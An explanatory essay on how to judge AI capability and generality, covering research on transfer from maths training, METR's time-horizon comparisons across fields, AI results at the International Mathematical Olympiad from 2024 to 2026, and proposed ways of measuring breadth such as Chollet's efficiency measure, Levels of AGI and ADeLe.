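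In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained models of several sizes on maths problems. The models got better at maths they had not seen in training, from school exercises to difficult competition questions. They improved only slightly at writing programs and answering science questions. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, which involve using a list of clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house.

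*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a more favourable result for two small models with about three and four billion weights. After reinforcement learning on maths, their scores for general reasoning and programming stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper describes this as effective transfer, but a steady score shows only that the training did no harm, and the programming gains are about as small as the marginal gains in the other experiment.

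Whether maths training improves a model's other abilities depends partly on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that had received extra maths training. Those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or extended their other abilities, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost abilities unrelated to maths. A failure to transfer can therefore result from the training method and doesn't prove that the abilities are separate.

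Transfer also depends on how similar the subjects are. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models and also trained new ones. It found large improvements in the subjects the training covered and some transfer between maths and programming, which both have strict rules and clear answers. It found little evidence of transfer to less structured subjects.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six kinds of task. Training a model on other kinds of task improved its performance in maths, programming and science. Performance in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Even in maths and programming, training on other tasks helped most readily with the easier problems.

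The researchers have a good explanation for this pattern. Models have already read a lot of maths, programming and science by the time reinforcement learning begins. Practice on almost any kind of problem can help them make better use of what they know, but it can't draw out knowledge they lack. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which AI systems train, gives the same explanation. It adds that moving to harder training problems can badly damage a model's performance on simpler, related ones.

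In these results, training on maths helps with programming but does little for less structured subjects, so the abilities are neither completely independent nor a single ability. Skills transfer best between the subjects that dominate the benchmark tables, which may partly explain why the general factor looks so strong.

The six-subject experiment also shows how a company could get broad improvement without much transfer. A model trained on a simple mixture of all six kinds of task improved broadly, and the kinds barely interfered with each other. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the same is true of the largest commercial models, which learn from a much wider mixture.

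### How fast different fields improve

A general factor doesn't show whether a model is as good at operating a computer as it is at maths, or whether the two skills are improving at the same rate. Comparing fields requires a common scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, uses the time a task takes a skilled person.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task that it completes half the time. If a task takes a person *t* minutes and the model's horizon is *h* minutes, METR estimates the chance of success as

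1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here β measures how much harder tasks become for the model as they get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

METR applied this approach to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for Tesla's driving system.

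| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | 4 to 64 times |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months | About 1.5 times |

A model that could handle 100-minute software tasks could handle only one- to three-minute tasks when it had to operate a computer by clicking and typing. That gap is about five to seven doublings in task length, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was roughly two years behind software work.

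The same general-purpose models produced the results in the first two rows, so one set of weights can be far better at some tasks than at others. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them. METR doubts that they explain the whole gap, because models also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark on which they can read a web page's underlying structure.

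Tesla's driving system is a separate network with its own training, so its slow improvement isn't evidence of what a chatbot can do. It does show that systems can improve at very different rates even when they share many of the same inputs, including better chips and the same basic kind of network.

The figures show that we can't use a rise in programming scores to work out how much a model has improved at another task, even if the two scores usually rise together. But none of this settles whether the deep version or the contingent one is right, since a student who becomes generally better at studying will still progress faster in some subjects than in others.

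The individual numbers are only approximate. METR worked from published scores rather than running new tests, and where a score was only an overall percentage, as many were, it had to assume that β was 0.6. For several benchmarks nobody had timed people doing the tasks, so METR estimated the times. Its figures for the AIME, an American maths competition, rest partly on assumptions about how long students spend on each question. Some horizons are also longer or shorter than any task in the benchmark.

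Time is not always a good measure of difficulty either. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about one scene doesn't become much harder because the film is longer. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job was a poor guide to whether a model could complete it.

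The data mostly describe models from early 2025 and before, so the differences between fields are more useful today than the horizons. METR warns that benchmarks tend to cover fields where AI is already fairly good, and that they are easier than real work because a computer must be able to score the answers easily. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that none of these benchmarks test. METR also had very few examples of fields with short horizons, and could not say whether such fields will catch up or stall.

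## How to judge a new milestone

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) provides something close to a natural experiment for interpreting AI news. Each year the world's best school students attempt six new problems, and from 2024 to 2026 AI companies announced medal-level scores on them. The contest's format stayed the same, while the AI systems changed from specialised provers to general-purpose models.

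Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. They must write complete proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

### Silver, gold and a perfect score

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) reports a gold-medal score for a version of the company's general-purpose model, Gemini, using Deep Think, a mode that explores several solutions in parallel. OpenAI announced the same score for an unreleased model (statements collected in the blog post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*).

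AI models first achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad in 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported one by Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app. Huawei announced another the same week.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 | Xiaohongshu's system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
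| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | Contest limit | Contest limit | A set limit, length unknown |
| Form of the problems | Formal language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language | Unknown |
| Help | People translated the problems | Extra training, a collection of solutions, general hints | No tools or internet, according to OpenAI | Custom harness with tools; no human help during the test, according to the company |
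| Graders | Two outside mathematicians | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Work besides mathematics | None | Yes, in other versions of Gemini | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, in the released version |

#### 2024

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A language model suggests steps, a search tries combinations of them, and the system trains on every proof that passes the check. This is AlphaZero's training method applied to theorems instead of board games. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the contest, and during the contest it kept training on variations of the contest problems.

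AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Their combined score was one point short of a gold medal.

The silver medal was good evidence that the training method was general, because a procedure for training systems to play board games also worked for proofs. But it was no evidence of a general system, since Google DeepMind needed two systems for a single contest and neither was useful outside mathematics.

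#### 2025

The rise from 28 points to 35 is weak evidence of a steady climb because the 2025 problems were unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 means "brutal". The six 2025 problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Both companies' gold-medal models solved the first five and failed the last. The year before, the specialised system AlphaProof had scored lower but solved a problem rated 40, much harder than any the gold-medal models solved.

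Some AI systems could already solve problems at this level. In May 2025 Deep Think solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved the olympiad problem rated 25 in at least one of four tries, though for each try it wrote 32 drafts and submitted the one it judged best. It was still far from winning a medal overall. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions so that they can't have trained on the questions, found that the models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, or fewer than 17 points.

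Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed better reliability rather than a new ability. The companies could submit only one answer per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps. This reliability is a useful advance because no computer could check these proofs the way Lean checks AlphaProof's.

The bigger change from 2024 was breadth. The models read the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. OpenAI's Noam Brown said researchers had spent years on Go and poker programs that each mastered one narrow field, but that OpenAI's model was not specific to the olympiad. Outsiders could not check his claim about the model because OpenAI had not released it.

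Google's model was a more specialised version of Gemini that had extra training on proofs and could consult a collection of good solutions. Two months later, Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reported that "an advanced version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had also reached gold level in programming. It isn't clear whether this was the same version that took the olympiad. Even so, nobody could have adapted AlphaGeometry 2 to a programming contest in two months.

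People also disagreed about what the grading proved. Google called its result "officially graded", and the president of the IMO confirmed the 35 points. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objects that consulting individual coordinators is not the same as grading through channels endorsed by everyone in charge of the contest. Google also said in its announcement that the IMO's review did not cover the system or how the company had used it. The proofs were therefore correct, but we have only Google's word for the conditions under which its system produced them.

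#### The same exam under different rules

The mathematician Terence Tao explained why those conditions matter by imagining a team leader who bends the rules for six students. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow computers and textbooks, let them work together, give hints, or submit only the best of their six solutions. If no solution is good enough, the leader can quietly withdraw the team. The students still write every solution, but a team that might miss a bronze medal under normal rules could reliably win gold.

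Choosing the best of several attempts can greatly improve results. If each of six students has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one will solve it 88% of the time. Their team leader has to recognise the right solution to benefit from this, so a model that selects among its own drafts also has to be good at judging proofs.

AI companies have used several of these changes. AlphaProof had extra time and rewritten questions, Deep Think had hints and parallel attempts, and Xiaohongshu's system had tools. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* replied that almost all school students would still score zero with nearly every advantage Tao listed. That is a good reason to believe the models are very strong at mathematics, but it doesn't help compare one model with another or show whether the strength extends beyond mathematics.

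#### 2026

Seven of the 666 students in the 2026 contest had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu's system also scored a perfect 42, which put it level with the world's best contestants under 20.

According to van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, Xiaohongshu got the score with a branch of dots3-note Preview, the model it released in August. The company ran the branch inside its own harness, which generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The downloadable release includes neither the branch nor the harness, but many readers attributed the score to the released model.

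The released model's other scores are uneven. By the company's figures, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 81.4% to 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But it scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, behind the 88.3% scored by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One version's perfect olympiad score was a poor guide to how the released version would rank at programming.

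General-purpose models may have done better on a less official test. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he gave the 2026 problems to four leading models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all four scored 42. It is unknown how he graded the proofs. If the scores are right, the olympiad has become too easy to show which leading model is best, or whether next year's models have improved.

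### Measuring breadth separately from skill

A medal measures a system's skill but not the breadth of its abilities. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure breadth, which differ mainly in whether they assess what a system can already do or how easily it learns something new.

#### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The full definition, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, takes into account what a system knew beforehand, how much it practised and how far the task differs from what it has met. Once a system has reached a chosen level of skill at a task, a simplified version of his measure is

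efficiency = D / (P + E)

Here *D* is the difficulty of generalising from earlier experience to the task, *P* is the relevant prior knowledge the builders put in, and *E* is the experience the system needed. Intelligence is then the average efficiency over many tasks.

Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, and that D is 50 in arbitrary units. Both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 90 units of practice, so its efficiency is 50/(10 + 90), or 0.5. The second needs only 10, so its efficiency is 50/(10 + 10), or 2.5. If engineers write 80 units of strategy into the first program, it also needs only 10 units of practice. Its efficiency is still 0.5, because the engineers have only replaced practice with their own knowledge.

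This measure would have lowered AlphaGo's score. Its policy network learned from 160,000 human games before any self-play. Someone who played eight one-hour games a day would need about 55 years to play that many.

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark applies part of the idea by scoring how few actions a model needs in an unfamiliar game. It doesn't count experience from before the test, so a company can raise its model's score by training it on thousands of similar games.

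In *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard object that tests of this kind don't predict which models people find useful. They found that models' rankings on two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks differed markedly from their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is a problem for anyone choosing a chatbot by its ARC-AGI scores, but it is only a weak objection to the definition, because a model can learn new games quickly and still write answers that voters dislike.

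Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality directly, by plotting how a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder. They count a model as more general if its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty. They calculate this spread, S, from

S² = ∫ (h − m)² × ψ(h) dh

where *h* is difficulty, *ψ(h)* is the success rate at that difficulty, and *m* is the average difficulty of the model's successes. Generality is 1/S.

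Taken literally, the formula gives a model a lower generality score as it improves. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond, S² is H³/12. If H is 6, the model's generality is about 0.24. A better model that solves everything up to 12 has a generality of about 0.08, even though it solves everything the first model does and more.

#### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI, after *artificial general intelligence*, a common name for AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. One side of the grid divides systems into narrow and general. The other rates how well they perform:

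| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The proposal classed Deep Blue and AlphaGo as "virtuoso" narrow systems and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "emerging" general system. Its grid rates skill and breadth separately, so a system can rank high on one and low on the other. ChatGPT, for example, is broader than a 1979 chess program but lost to it at chess.

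The proposal requires a wide range of tasks rather than every task. This weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that the underlying definition of AGI is unachievable because no system with limited resources can perform well at every task without having to learn. The difficulty is deciding which tasks belong in the range. A model that is expert at mathematics and clumsy at operating a computer could be rated at different levels depending on the choice.

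#### Ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, provides a partial basis for choosing the tasks. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and executive functions (planning and self-control). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

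They propose a test in three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and have an outside group check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats.

This approach produces a profile of ten percentages. An olympiad medal is evidence mainly about reasoning and problem solving, so it leaves most of the profile blank. Burnell and colleagues concede that several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

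They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools and harness, because these parts are increasingly hard to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that a model counts as more intelligent when someone gives it better software, much as a person would seem cleverer with a calculator.

The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method, object that the framework has no general scale of difficulty. Beating 80% of people on one set of memory tasks doesn't show how the system would do on a harder set. The team has a stake in the matter, but the objection is sound, because a percentile shows where a system ranks in a group, and predicting success at a new task also requires knowing how hard the task is.

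#### ADeLe

ADeLe starts by rating the tasks instead of the systems:

1. Experts write a scale for each of 18 demands that a task can make, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular science.
2. The scales are the basis for rating every question in a collection of benchmarks.
3. A model answers the questions, and its results show how its success rate falls as each demand rises.
4. The method compares this profile with the ratings of a new task and predicts how likely the model is to succeed.

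Suppose a model can answer questions that need expert knowledge but fails when they need more than two or three steps of reasoning. Its average score on a medical exam might still be excellent, because the exam mostly tests recall. ADeLe would predict that the model will struggle with a patient whose symptoms have to be worked through in order, even if nobody had tested it on such a case.

The team tried this on 15 language models. Their scoring measure was equivalent to picking one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, and checking whether ADeLe had given the first a better chance of a correct answer. Guessing would succeed half the time. Depending on the model, ADeLe succeeded between 78% and 88% of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, and slightly less often, between 73% and 85%, on tasks outside the data behind its profiles.

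The team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those that the questions demanded. The overlap was zero for nine benchmarks and no higher than 40% for the others, so benchmark names evidently often overstate what the benchmarks test.

The main weakness of these results is their age. The team developed the method by March 2025, tested it on models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and acknowledges that much more capable models have appeared since. The scales may need new upper levels, and the predictions may not be as accurate for a model that works on a task for hours.

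### Six questions

None of these methods is much help on the day of an announcement. ADeLe needs a model's answers to thousands of rated questions, and the ten-faculty profile needs tests that don't exist yet. The olympiad results suggest some questions that a reader can ask straight away:

1. *Was it the same system that does other things?* The answer has to concern the version that achieved the result, as Xiaohongshu's separate branch shows.
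2. *Were the tasks unseen?* It also helps to know whether they were any harder than tasks that AI systems could already do, which the 2025 problems mostly were not.
3. *What did the harness and people supply?* This includes translation, hints, tools, hand-written knowledge and the choice of the best attempt.
4. *What did it cost in computing and data?* A result that takes a warehouse of chips may still be important, but part of the credit belongs to the budget.
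5. *Did scores on unrelated tasks rise with the same release?* Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports gains in programming, computer use, office work, mathematics and science over the previous Opus model.
6. *Has anyone independent repeated it?* Outside graders can confirm that a proof is correct. To confirm how the system produced it, somebody else has to run the system.

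The table applies the questions to seven results. "Unknown" means that the company has not published the answer or the public evidence is inconclusive.

| Result | Does other things? | Unseen tasks? | Supplied by people or harness | Computing and data | Unrelated scores rose? | Independently repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | No | New games, familiar rules | Chess features, opening book, endgame tables | 480 custom chips | No | Yes, by later chess programs |
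| AlphaGo, 2016 | No | New games, familiar rules | Some Go features and patterns | Up to 280 graphics chips; 160,000 human games and 30 million of its own | No | Yes, by later Go programs |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | No | New traffic, mapped areas | Maps, path checks, remote staff | Unknown | No | Partly, in a study of crash rates |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | No | Yes | Translation by people | Up to three days; millions of practice problems; hardware unknown | No | Partly, by a similar system in 2025 |
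| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Yes, though this version had extra training | Yes | Solutions to consult, general hints | Unknown | Unknown for this version | Unknown |
| OpenAI's olympiad model, 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes | No tools, according to OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | No, the model was unreleased |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | Yes | New games, public format | Software for keeping notes or managing memory | Training unknown | Not shown by this test | ARC Prize ran the test |

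The similar system in the AlphaProof row is from the company Harmonic. It also writes formal proofs, and it solved the five easier problems in 2025. For Gemini Deep Think, Epoch AI mentions a professor who claimed to get the same gold-medal score with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro and a harness, without extra training. Nobody had independently verified this claim, so the table entry is "unknown".

The results differ most on the first question. If the answer is no, the win is at best evidence about a method, however well the system does on the other questions. GPT-6 Astra is the strongest candidate for a general system, because it is a general-purpose model and an outside organisation tested it on games with hidden rules. But the games' format is public, which leaves room for practice on similar games, and the model's score depended heavily on the harness.

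The column on computing and data is the least complete for recent systems. DeepMind published the number of chips in AlphaGo's largest version, so Brundage could estimate how much of the win came from hardware. Nobody outside the companies can make the same estimate for the 2025 olympiad models, so any claim about how much of their improvement came from better techniques is partly a guess.

### Where the questions can mislead

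A reader who used only the questions about breadth would have dismissed two of the decade's most useful advances, AlphaGo and the transformer, as narrow. AlphaGo does badly on these questions, but its combination of search and self-play led to AlphaZero, whose training method produced AlphaProof. The transformer would also have done badly in 2017, because its designers built it for translation and each trained network did one job.

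One safeguard is to judge the method separately from the system, as Brundage suggested, by asking how much of the design people would have to change for a different task. For AlphaGo, this became clear only when AlphaZero succeeded at other games, so early judgments about a method should be tentative, even when the judgment about the system is not.

A company can also get an undeserved "yes" to the first question by putting a mathematics model, a programming model and a chatbot behind one name and sending each request to the right one. For the purposes of Kaplan's argument, this is still a set of separate tools, even though customers see a single system. Burnell and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so an outsider may be unable to tell which kind it is.

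Even when one model's scores on unrelated subjects rise together, the gains may come from separate training for each subject, so a "yes" to the fifth question doesn't prove that a single ability improved.

A result that takes a lot of time or computing power can look less important than it is. The 2024 systems needed up to three days to solve a problem, but a year later different systems solved a whole session's problems within four and a half hours. A slow first success is weak evidence of what ordinary users can have now, but it is better evidence that more efficient versions are worth looking for.

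Finally, the questions measure generality, which is not the same as usefulness. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that with limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will usually beat one that covers many. The olympiad results don't settle this, because the general-purpose models of 2025 scored higher than the specialised systems of 2024 but on easier problems. Specialisation has worked well for Waymo's taxis, which can only drive. Their injury rate matters much more to someone deciding whether to ride in one than whether the software can do other tasks.
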